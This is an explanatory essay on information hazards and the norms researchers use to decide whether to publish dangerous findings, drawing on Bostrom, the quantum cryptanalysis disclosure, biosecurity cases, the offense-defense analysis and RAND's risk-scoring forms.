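# Norms for sharing dangerous research among researchers of advanced technologies and catastrophic risks

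## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Researchers normally publish their findings so that colleagues can check them and build on them. But some findings, such as the genome of a lethal virus or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, would also help someone who wanted to do damage. Biologists, nuclear physicists, computer-security researchers and AI developers have all had to decide how to handle such findings, and their fields have developed disclosure norms, which are shared expectations about what a member may publish, to whom and when.

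Craig Gidney, a quantum-computing researcher at Google, faced this problem in 2025. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum, and much web traffic and encrypted messaging. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could break it. Gidney found a better way to carry out one step of the attack, which cut the computing resources the attack would need about tenfold. Gidney (2026) recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that researchers had simply published earlier improvements of this kind, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would take before they can plan for it. This time there was pushback. Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer existing within years at between 10% and 50%. If one did come that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their vulnerable systems in time, and a published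 improvement could help attackers more than defenders.

Staying silent also carried a risk. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that eventually reported the result, argues that people who overestimate the resources an attack requires will think they have a safety margin and delay moving to new cryptography, which is slow for a blockchain. The team, which included Gidney, therefore published its estimate that an attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates, but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions a quantum computer would follow. It instead released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets strangers confirm that the team has a working circuit of the stated size without seeing it. The company's announcement,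 *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), urged other research teams to do the same.

The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, worked out circuits with similar resource requirements after reading the team's earlier papers, one of which explained a closely related trick for multiplication. Gidney congratulated him and concluded that in future "we should just publish openly." That may be right, though the episode is weak evidence either way. No machine existed that could run the circuits, so whether they were secret or public for those two months could hardly have affected anyone's safety.

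### Bostrom's definition

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may itself do harm or enable someone to do harm. "Infohazard" is the usual short form.

The definition is narrower than it looks because it covers only harm from true information. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people, but Bostrom sets such cases aside as obvious. He also leaves out harm done by giving an order, such as a dictator's command to invade, because the harm comes from the command rather than from any information it conveys.

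The term is wider because "harm" here includes harm to one party, even when the information does more good than harm overall. If a job applicant gets a job by knowing more than a rival, that knowledge was a hazard to the rival. The possibility that the police will learn where a criminal is hiding is a hazard to the criminal, even if everyone else would welcome it. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't specify who might be harmed. The word "hazard" also refers to a risk, so the harm need not occur. A paper on a technique that looked dangerous, given what people knew at the time, posed a hazard when it came out, even if the technique later turned out to be useless.

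Bostrom catalogues these harms without estimating how common or serious they are or comparing them with the benefits of information, and leaves policy outside the paper's scope. Bostrom's remarks on how to respond are less favourable to secrecy than the paper's reputation might suggest. In many cases, Bostrom writes, the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information may be so large that societies still gather and share too little of it. Sometimes the danger comes from partial knowledge, and the remedy is to tell people the rest. Bostrom also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

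The 2011 paper closes by describing two opposed attitudes without choosing between them, so it is not an authority for keeping any particular result secret. One attitude is to give up the unconditional devotion to truth that universities profess and to think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Outsiders would join that discussion because scholars are biased in favour of their own fields. The other is to stay loyal to free inquiry and accept the losses. Bostrom observes that perhaps the best argument for the second attitude is itself about an information hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and each convenient exception may weaken them.

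### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information is shared and by the kind of harm it causes. Three of these forms come up often in arguments about publishing research.

A **data hazard** is a risk created by spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In the quantum case, the data were the circuits, which an attacker with a suitable machine could have run more or less as written.

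An **idea hazard** is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. The thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works also shows that the effort will not be wasted. Gidney makes the same point about the zero-knowledge proof, which hid the data but revealed that a solution exists. Knowing this for certain makes the solution easier to find, and Gidney cites the statistician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems after mistaking them for homework.

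An **attention hazard** can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that will work, and anything that points to a promising area shortens the search. Even defensive work can create this hazard. In Bostrom's example, experts who talk publicly and at length about the danger of viral weapons tell an adversary that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. The better the experts are at finding the worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity for one of its problems could easily multiply the number of people working on it a hundredfold. A public contest to design better circuits for the same step grew directly out of the paper.

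A precaution against one of these three hazards may do nothing about another. Leaving the methods section out of a paper addresses the data hazard, but it does little about an idea already disclosed in the abstract, and the conspicuous gap may make the attention hazard worse.

Bostrom's other three forms are the template, signaling and evocation hazards. In a template hazard, people copy a bad model. In a signaling hazard, an act reveals something about the person who performs it, as when able scholars avoid a topic because it attracts cranks. In an evocation hazard, a vivid description triggers states of mind that a dry one would not.

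### From spoilers to pathogens

The harms from information hazards range from trivial to catastrophic. When work made Bostrom's father miss an important football match, he would avoid the news all day so he could watch the repeat in suspense. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints. The hints were true and spoiled the evening, so they count as an information hazard, which Bostrom's catalogue calls a "spoiler hazard". The genome of a virus that could kill millions is also an information hazard. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were already public, while machines for synthesising DNA were getting better and easier to obtain.

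Accurate information also leaves people worse off in dozens of cases that have nothing to do with weapons. People who watched a wheel of fortune stop at a high number then gave higher estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad, and buyers know that the sellers know, so the good cars disappear from the market.

Disclosure norms concern only the few research findings that could seriously harm people who had no part in the research, usually because someone else uses the finding. They don't cover the football result or the wheel of fortune. A group at the research institute RAND drew a similar boundary for its own staff. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) start from Bostrom's definition, note that most information could conceivably serve a harmful purpose,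 and define a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern". This is information that can be misused with little or no modification and that poses a significant threat with broad consequences, for instance to public health, agriculture or national security.

### What it is not

The RAND wording comes almost unchanged from the definition of *dual-use research of concern*, the established term in biology. The American government's 2024 policy applied that term to life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to threaten public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. The two definitions are not quite synonymous, although Atanda and colleagues call them that, because dual-use research of concern includes technologies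 and products as well as information, as their own paper notes. The term also applies to the research itself, so an experiment can qualify before it produces any results. An information hazard lies in what people might learn, and it can arise without any laboratory work, from a literature review or a well-chosen list of weak points. RAND wanted a framework for that kind of output in areas the older rules did not fit well, such as AI applied to biology.

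The 2024 policy is no longer in place. In July 2026 the White House approved its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), hosted by ASPR, a federal preparedness office. According to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, the new policy covers two kinds of work. The first is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which loses federal support and in which scientists alter a pathogen or toxin in ways that can make it more harmful or more transmissible. The second is research with partners in foreign countries or entities of concern. Because these categories classify experiments and collaborations, they give little help to a biologist who already has a worrying finding and must decide whom to tell. The older definition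 still describes more clearly what makes such a finding worrying.

Some state secrets are information hazards, but the two categories differ. Information becomes a state secret when a government decides to protect it, but its status as a hazard depends on what people could do with it. A ministry can classify a harmless memo, and a university laboratory can discover something dangerous that no official has seen. The two categories do overlap. The position of a camouflaged army, for example, poses what Bostrom calls an "enemy hazard", the risk that an opponent grows stronger by learning something.

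Bostrom's catalogue also includes trade secrets, under "intellectual property hazard". A leak harms the firm that loses its advantage but may benefit its customers. He also lists an "embarrassment hazard" and gives it some weight, citing a study that found that the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee voiced less dissent once members knew that detailed transcripts would be published. But here too, the person who wants secrecy is often the one with the most to lose from disclosure.

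The breadth of Bostrom's definition is a weakness. A laboratory that wanted to hide a failed safety test could call the result an information hazard and be correct under the definition. The remedy is to ask who would be harmed and how. An argument for withholding research needs to show that the harm would fall on people other than those keeping the secret.

*Misinformation* is the easiest concept to distinguish from an information hazard, because it is false. People can answer a false claim with a true one, but they can't do the same with a working recipe for a weapon because it contains no error to correct.

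### The dispute over the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to Bostrom's usage in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). Yudkowsky gives the example of a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society as a whole would much prefer that nobody knew. A spoiler, by contrast, harms the person who hears it, and that person would pay a little not to be told. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for information like spoilers, where the natural response is "Don't tell me that", and worried that the word's "strange and mystical connotations" would spread to the far more ordinary case of knowledge that is useful to its holder and bad for everyone else.

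That left the ordinary case without a name. Yudkowsky first leaned towards "sociohazard", then preferred "outfohazard", which a commenter called shminux had suggested, and finally settled on "exfohazard" because he kept remembering the word that way. The term caught on to a degree, and LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, the topic page of the online forum where this argument took place, lists posts with "exfohazard" in the title from 2022 to 2025. The page itself uses Bostrom's definition.

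One commenter replying to Yudkowsky agreed that the two meanings need to be distinguished but thought he had proposed renaming the wrong one. The commenter argued that it made more sense to keep "infohazard" for Bostrom's sense, because people in biodefence already used it that way in their work and the sense of knowledge that harms the knower was quite uncommon. The same commenter had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for that rarer sense, and admitted that it had not caught on either.

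The reply is more convincing where research is concerned, though Yudkowsky is right that in ordinary English a hazard is normally a danger to the person who meets it. RAND's biosecurity staff were still using Bostrom's definition in 2025, three years after the post. The newer word also tends to prejudge whether a particular piece of information should be shared. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, explains "exfohazard" as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". Bostrom's term implies only that there is a risk, so people can call a result hazardous and still decide that they ought to publish it. From here on, "infohazard" has Bostrom's meaning, and in the cases that follow the harm would fall mainly on people other than the researcher who holds the result.

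## Whom the guidance was written for

Most people will never have anything like Gidney's circuits and would gain little from hours of studying information hazards. In 2020 Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent), tried to work out who should study them. Its natural readers were effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and rationalists, who gather on forums such as LessWrong. The group wrote *What are information hazards?* because many of these readers already used the term, often without defining it, and many had not read Bostrom's 34-page paper.

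In a companion post, Convergence Analysis concluded, as a rough rule of thumb, that the subject is worth the time of people who research or often think about advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. It acknowledged that only a small proportion of people will ever develop information that could cause a catastrophe, but argued that they may be unusually common among effective altruists and rationalists, and that even a small chance of causing a very large harm is worth taking seriously. It added that many more people can do harm by passing on dangerous information than by discovering it.

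The group believes that, in some situations, the expected harm from developing or sharing one piece of information could exceed the expected good of everything else a person does in life. But it asks readers only to learn about the subject and recognise the few cases that need careful thought, because constant worry would paralyse them.

### How rare dangerous findings are

*One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article on dual-use research, describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues at an American environmental health institute wrote to 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, nine (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years. The survey probably undercounts dual-use work, since one editor had handled such manuscripts without ever having heard the term. But most dual-use work could never cause a catastrophe, so the figure is far too high as a count of catastrophic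 findings.

Official reviews may also miss a lot. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), three large British research funders began screening grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but there was little public explanation of how the screening was done. Atanda and colleagues report that America's biosecurity advisory board admitted the federal rules then in force caught only a small fraction of the relevant work. But catastrophic findings would be rare even if reviews missed many of them, so Convergence Analysis is very likely right on this point.

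Knowing that dangerous findings are rare doesn't help predict where they will turn up. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) examined three well-known cases. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Influenza researchers made a lethal bird flu contagious between mammals. Another group reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. All of these researchers were doing legitimate biology. They fit Convergence Analysis's rule of thumb because they worked with advanced biotechnology, but a post on an effective altruist forum would probably not have reached them.

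### Is the danger concentrated in one community?

The evidence that effective altruists and rationalists are unusually likely to find something dangerous is mostly testimony from inside the community. Nonlinear, an organisation that set out to launch new projects in the field, published summaries of the main writings on infohazards. It quotes a comment that effective altruists "have an impressive track record in coming up with novel and important ideas", and so have some chance of coming up with a dangerous one without trying very hard. The comment doesn't compare them with other groups, such as virologists, and people who are good at finding important ideas aren't necessarily good at finding dangerous ones.

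A better reason is that biosecurity researchers may be searching specifically for interesting threats, so a larger share of the ideas they come across will be risky. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish make this point in *Bioinfohazards* (2019), a guide to the risks of sharing and withholding biological information. Florian Dorner similarly suggests, in a note on Nonlinear's summaries, that hazards might arise more often when people preoccupied with existential risk think about a field than when its ordinary specialists do. This seems plausible and doesn't require anyone to be especially clever, but it applies equally to a defence ministry's analysts.

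There is also good reason to doubt that an amateur's dangerous idea is new. Another argument in Nonlinear's collection is that if someone without technical training thought of something in a day, experts have probably thought of it already. Dorner wonders whether they might have noticed it and kept quiet. Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the biotechnology paper, wrote in a comment on *Bioinfohazards* that with three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, he was roughly average in credentials at most expert meetings and well below average in experience. He added that he often found the literature had anticipated his ideas. One of the guide's authors replied that many effective altruists and rationalists seemed to understand the idea of an infohazard better than they understood biosecurity.

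The size of the community matters too. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community has 5,000 members, each ten times as likely as an ordinary researcher to discover something dangerous. A million ordinary researchers would still make twenty times as many dangerous discoveries as the community. Members of the community would have good reason to read the guidance, but a society that relied on their caution would overlook the researchers who make about 95% of the dangerous discoveries.

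The argument does not depend on the claim about concentration, because its conclusion applies to people based on what they research or think about, including a virologist who has never heard of effective altruism. The claim is not evidence that the community's members are the main source of danger or the best judges of it.

### Small chances of very large harms

The usual way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to multiply its probability by its size. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) sums this up in a slogan: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Bostrom holds that existential risks can deserve substantial concern even if someone could show they were very unlikely and very remote.

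Without some limit, multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms makes almost any lesson look reckless. A school chemistry teacher, for example, has a tiny chance of inspiring someone who might kill a billion people. The same multiplication also counts against secrecy, since a withheld paper has a tiny chance of containing the clue to a vaccine. In the botulinum case, the discoverers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it, which limited the number of groups that could develop one. When other laboratories later obtained strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

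Lewis and colleagues nevertheless think that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating a danger has worse consequences than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. These two pieces of advice can conflict, as they did in the botulinum case, where withholding the sequence delayed the tests that would have shown how dangerous the toxin was.

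How likely a catastrophe must be before the guidance applies depends on how much the guidance asks of researchers. Nonlinear estimates that its summaries and the most important posts take one to four hours to read. That much reading is worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is remote, and it is roughly what Convergence Analysis asks for. Withholding a result or abandoning a line of research is a much greater sacrifice, so the possibility of catastrophe is not enough to justify it, and someone has to estimate the probability. Atanda and colleagues warn that a scoring chart can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, though the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For unlikely but grave outcomes, they recommend calculating the expected harm directly.

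The small-chance premise is also more persuasive for a field than for any one researcher, who could dismiss so small a risk. If a thousand researchers each run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of setting off a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, which is too high for the field to dismiss.

### Passing information on

Some unusually direct evidence supports the claim that people can do harm by repeating what others discovered. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about biological and chemical weapons: "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy the weapons were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message and dates the start of the programme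 to the following month. People could voice that concern without having discovered anything themselves. Lewis and colleagues cite an older parallel, in which Japan learned from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol that Western powers thought such weapons useful.

But al-Qaeda never carried out the large anthrax attack it had planned. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientific knowledge and plenty of money, yet CTC Sentinel (2026) concludes that it never built a true weapon of mass destruction, though it could cause panic with smaller attacks. So a careless remark can start a weapons project without supplying most of what it needs. Lewis and colleagues expect publicity to matter most where there are many unsophisticated bad actors, because they might never have the key idea themselves, while a few highly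 capable ones would probably find it anyway.

A careless person can also act on someone else's dangerous idea without malice. Crawford and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills rabbits, which began to spread in New Zealand in 1997 after the government had refused permission to use it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. Crawford and colleagues also describe a case in which talk made research safer. In 1972 a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned a plan to use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard of the plan and warned Berg that the virus could cause tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory hadn't fully thought through.

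Convergence Analysis is probably right that many more people can spread a hazard than can create one. But this premise also applies to many people outside the audience named in the conclusion. Journalists, press officers and politicians pass on far more information than most researchers do. The group accepts that other people might need an adapted version of its advice.

### Other texts and their readers

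Someone working alone needs different guidance from someone with a manager, a budget or a security clearance. Bostrom wrote his catalogue of harms for any reader, who need only notice the kinds that are easy to overlook. Lewis and colleagues wrote for biologists and security practitioners, who can do something about those harms. They want scientists to look for likely hazards before an experiment begins, consider how much the result would help good and bad actors, and then release it in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors.

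Crawford and colleagues wrote for less confident readers. They report that newcomers to biosecurity are told to stay away from the topic unless they are already experts, and that people end discussions by crying "Info hazard!" without explaining why. They argue against this in their guide, saying that readers must weigh the risks of giving ideas or practical details to malicious or careless people against the risks of secrecy, such as lost progress, dangerous work that nobody stops, and talented people who never enter the field.

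Lewis agreed with most of the advice, but in his experience the main reason for discretion often had nothing to do with infohazards. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful interests and delicate politics, and inexperienced enthusiasts can alienate the people whose support they need. That is a reasonable argument for learning the field before campaigning in it, but a poor one for telling people not to think about it. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a later forum post about effective altruists in the field, reports that senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard, but newcomers who can't learn the reasons for discretion defer to them anyway, and some fix on a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germicidal ultraviolet light.

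An employer can set much more definite rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to the employees, interns and collaborators of an AI company, and covers only information that would speed up the development of more capable AI. The company's interest in a technique for faster training counts as a presumptive infohazard, even if the technique is already in the literature. An employee has to ask whether a colleague needs to know something, which is easier to answer than whether it is dangerous. The company's reason for this strictness is that secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of thirty people in a company has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is only 21%.

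RAND's framework is for principal investigators (the scientists who lead projects), research managers and the people who fund them. An investigator fills in a form, usually in under half an hour, before submitting a proposal. If the project goes ahead, a longer form follows within eight weeks, and the team repeats both at the end. Some questions, such as whether anyone could trace misuse back to its source, may be beyond the investigator's expertise, so "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The investigator has to describe the hazard honestly but doesn't have to decide alone how to handle it, because managers review the forms and can call in independent experts.

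Unlike most researchers, funders can act before a result exists. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, gives them three steps for reviewing proposals. The first is to check, in a few minutes, whether the work is high-risk at all, for example because it would make a pathogen more dangerous. This suits a funder with many applications to review, but is no use to someone who has just had a worrying idea.

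### A student with a published paper

Suppose a biology student reads a published paper, realises that its method could help someone make a disease harder to treat, and wants to alert an official who works on biological defence. RAND's forms don't fit, because the student has no project and no manager to review it. Bostrom's catalogue classes the risk as an attention hazard but gives no instructions. Convergence Analysis's rule of thumb applies if the student often thinks about such risks. Convergence Analysis also warns about passing information on, which the student is about to do.

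The paper is already public, so hiding its contents from the official would achieve little. It is harder to judge whether the student has added anything. If the paper discusses the possible misuse, the student is only referring the official to that discussion. But if the student made the connection alone, perhaps by combining two papers, it may be new, in which case the message would be its first disclosure. Lewis and colleagues argue that the most hazardous piece of a puzzle is the one others would find hardest to discover, and that it need not be an experimental result.

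Telling the official still seems right, provided the student is careful about how much to write down. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on infohazards in biosecurity, says people have to talk about threats to win resources for defence, but without giving away recipes or very specific ideas. A member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need to know. A first message could therefore name the paper, describe the concern in general terms and ask who should hear the rest. It shouldn't include a worked-out method of attack. A public campaign to have the paper withdrawn would be worse than a private message or silence, because it would advertise the danger.

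Asking someone first would help. Lewis recommends this to anyone unsure about a hazard and offered to take such questions himself, and a supervisor or university biosafety officer might do as well. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* proposes a manual and a hotline for newcomers with these questions. Without them, a student who has heard only that beginners should stay away may well say nothing. The official would probably have known already, but if not, the defenders would miss the warning even though anyone could still read the method in the journal.

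## How to judge whether a result is dangerous to share

Researchers have to decide whether a result is worth worrying about before they decide whom to tell, and Convergence Analysis proposed a quick test for this. The first step is to apply the group's rule of thumb about who should study infohazards at all. Researchers covered by that rule then ask whether the information is potent, meaning it could have a large effect, and whether it is counterfactually rare, meaning few other people have it or would soon find it anyway. Information that is both deserves careful thought before the researcher develops it further or shares it.

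### Potency and rarity

Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. Convergence Analysis contrasts the knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible, which is highly potent, with the knowledge of what someone ate for breakfast, which is not. Potent information can also be harmless, such as the fact that washing hands is a good idea. The group recommends asking the same questions when considering whether a beneficial finding is worth publicising.

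The rarity of a result depends on how much specialised knowledge someone needs to reach it, how counterintuitive it is, and what people stand to gain by finding and sharing it. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so trying to hide this would achieve nothing. Governments can instead control uranium, which would-be bomb makers are short of, and promote norms against building the weapons. Convergence Analysis calls these "implementation-related responses" and recommends them when dangerous knowledge is potent but common.

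A new way to engineer a virus may give an attacker the knowledge they lack. Such potent and rare information calls for "information-related responses", such as avoiding the line of research, pushing for review before the experiments begin, or discouraging discussion outside academic publications. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a current example, a proposal by researchers to protect dangerous biological data before bad actors can use it with AI tools.

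The test of whether a result is already known doesn't specify who must know it. Western experts had discussed biological weapons for decades before al-Qaeda took notice of them, yet the idea's spread to al-Qaeda still did harm. A researcher who asks only whether colleagues already know something could easily miss this risk.

People also both overestimate and underestimate how rare an idea is. A comment under the post quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, some of whose friends were sure around 2010 that nobody in government would recognise the importance of superintelligence within a decade. Barack Obama then talked about it in an interview. But someone else is not always about to publish the same result. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined papers from ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2025, and found that simultaneous discoveries were about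 ten times rarer than in physics. The study may have undercounted them, since a team that loses a race often drops its paper or changes the subject.

For information that passes both tests, Convergence Analysis lists possible responses, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic. The researcher could decide the risk is low enough and share everything, finish the work but hold it back for now, think longer about the risk, or present the result in a way that makes misuse less likely. More drastic options are to release only part of the result, release it only to some people, or abandon the work. A very worried researcher might also watch for others approaching the same result and warn them or the authorities, or even delete research notes. At any stage, the researcher could help develop countermeasures.

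The group gives little guidance on choosing among these. It does point out that researchers can often start cautiously and share more later, but they can't take back a published paper. It also warns that people may be able to reconstruct the missing part of a result from the part they have, as roughly happened with Gidney's circuits.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biological result would enable someone to start an epidemic that kills a million people. Once the result is public, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone does this, so each year that it is public adds 100 expected deaths. If other researchers would otherwise publish the same result in three years, publishing now adds 300 expected deaths. If they would publish it next month, publishing now adds about 8.

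Now suppose the result also helps doctors treat an existing disease and saves 50 lives a year. Publishing three years early saves 150 people but leads to 300 deaths, so it's better to wait. Publishing a month early saves about 4 people and leads to about 8 deaths, so waiting is still better, but the trouble of keeping a secret might outweigh such a small difference. In this example, the result's rarity affects how much is at stake but not which option is better, because the harm and the benefit both build up at a steady rate.

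The better option depends on the yearly chance of misuse. If that chance is 1 in 20,000, the 50 expected deaths a year equal the 50 lives saved. The researcher should wait if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and publish if it is 1 in 50,000, but nobody can tell these probabilities apart for an attack that has never happened. A pessimist who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 would expect publishing three years early to cause 3,000 deaths, while an optimist who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 would expect 30. The benefit is also a guess, as it was for the scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence.

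The figure of 300 also assumes that no defence ever appears. Suppose instead that a fully effective vaccine would be ready two years after its makers learned of the danger. If they learn of it from the published paper, the world is exposed for two years whether the paper comes out now or three years from now. The expected toll is 200 either way, so publishing early doesn't raise it. If the discoverer tells the vaccine makers privately and waits to publish until the vaccine is ready, the toll falls to almost nothing, provided nobody leaks the secret. Whether a defence is possible, and who can start work on it, may therefore matter more than rarity.

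### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to work out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They consider mainly deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a result could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

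To judge how much a result would help attackers, researchers can first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. If not, they can ask whether attackers could use it, which would require finding the paper and understanding it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others supply one piece of a long and expensive project. Attackers can also misuse defensive research, for example by studying a detection system to learn how to evade it.

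Publishing a dangerous result most helps attackers who can apply it but couldn't have discovered it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." More capable attackers would have found the result without help, and less capable ones can't use it. Within the Goldilocks zone, ready-made code is most useful to attackers with little skill, since experts could write it themselves after reading the paper, while a deep insight is most useful to experts who had narrowly missed it.

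Defenders also gain little from what they already know or can't use. Publication helps them if it persuades more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses, because defenders may not know which one to fix. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders have probably already thought of it.

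*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on the biology tasks it studied. Its impact statement calls this finding a potential attention hazard but defends publishing it as a warning, arguing that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back safeguards. The argument is fairly strong on Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, because an attacker can find out what a model does by using it, while a regulator who wants to require safeguards needs evidence that others will accept.

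By this analysis, software flaws are relatively safe to disclose. A programmer can often write a repair, or patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Secrecy offers limited protection because someone else may well find the same flaw. Developers also tend to patch flaws before they become public. In the set studied for *PoCEvolve* (2026), they had patched 97.1% before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days.

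Research on pathogens is often dangerous to share. Scientists still have no HIV vaccine after decades of work, and knowing how to make a dangerous new virus might not help them develop a vaccine against it. Even a good vaccine has to be given to millions of people individually. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication makes more sense when scientists could develop a treatment reasonably soon, so their objection doesn't apply to all research on pathogens.

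Their other comparisons show that how easily people can protect themselves matters as much as the size of the harm. In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in locks that share a master key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing a weakness in software would have been normal practice, but building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand, and many wanted to keep the convenience of a master key. Publishing uranium-enrichment research in the 1960s would have been worse, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

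Shevlane and Dafoe compared AI research more closely to research on locks than to research on software, where flaws are easier to patch. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people's habit of recognising each other by voice can't be patched. Software might detect fake speech, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They thought AI researchers had adopted computer security's confidence in openness without checking that it suited AI.

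Convergence Analysis's potency and rarity test counts a result as less rare if another group will soon publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this consideration. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose several laboratories in the worked example are all within a month of the dangerous result. Each calculates that publishing first would cause only 8 expected deaths, so one of them publishes. If they had all agreed to wait three years, they would have prevented 300 expected deaths.

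Their question is the right one for a community that can agree on a rule. It is less useful to a researcher whose rival has already decided to publish, since staying silent then delays the result's release by a month at most. But a researcher usually doesn't know what rivals have decided, and may be able to ask them. Even though researchers with the same result may disagree about what to do with it, it would be a mistake to assume before asking that rivals will inevitably publish.

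### RAND's scoring procedure

An organisation with many projects needs to make these judgments consistently. The forms that Atanda and colleagues designed for RAND have 26 questions, and the project team answers them more than once because a hazard may be hard to see at the start. If the principal investigator expects no hazard and the managers agree, the process ends early. Otherwise the team describes the information, the people who might exploit it and the harm they could do. It must also describe the benefits, including any unrelated to the hazard. At the end of the project, before publication, managers compare the new answers with the earlier ones and look for unexpected hazards.

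The longer of the two forms has four questions about likelihood, which the team scores from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") on a scale adapted from the standard vocabulary of American intelligence agencies. Four more questions cover the consequences and how well anyone could manage them, including whether they would detect misuse early. The team scores these for impact, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). It then averages each set of scores and uses the two averages to place the project in a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact, where each square belongs to one of four risk classes.

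| Risk class | What happens to the project |
|---|---|
| Low | The research goes ahead with no special action. |
| Intermediate | The research goes ahead, but the team publishes it without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data. |
| High | The research goes ahead, but the team shares the results only with selected people who need to know. |
| Critical | The team does not do the research. |

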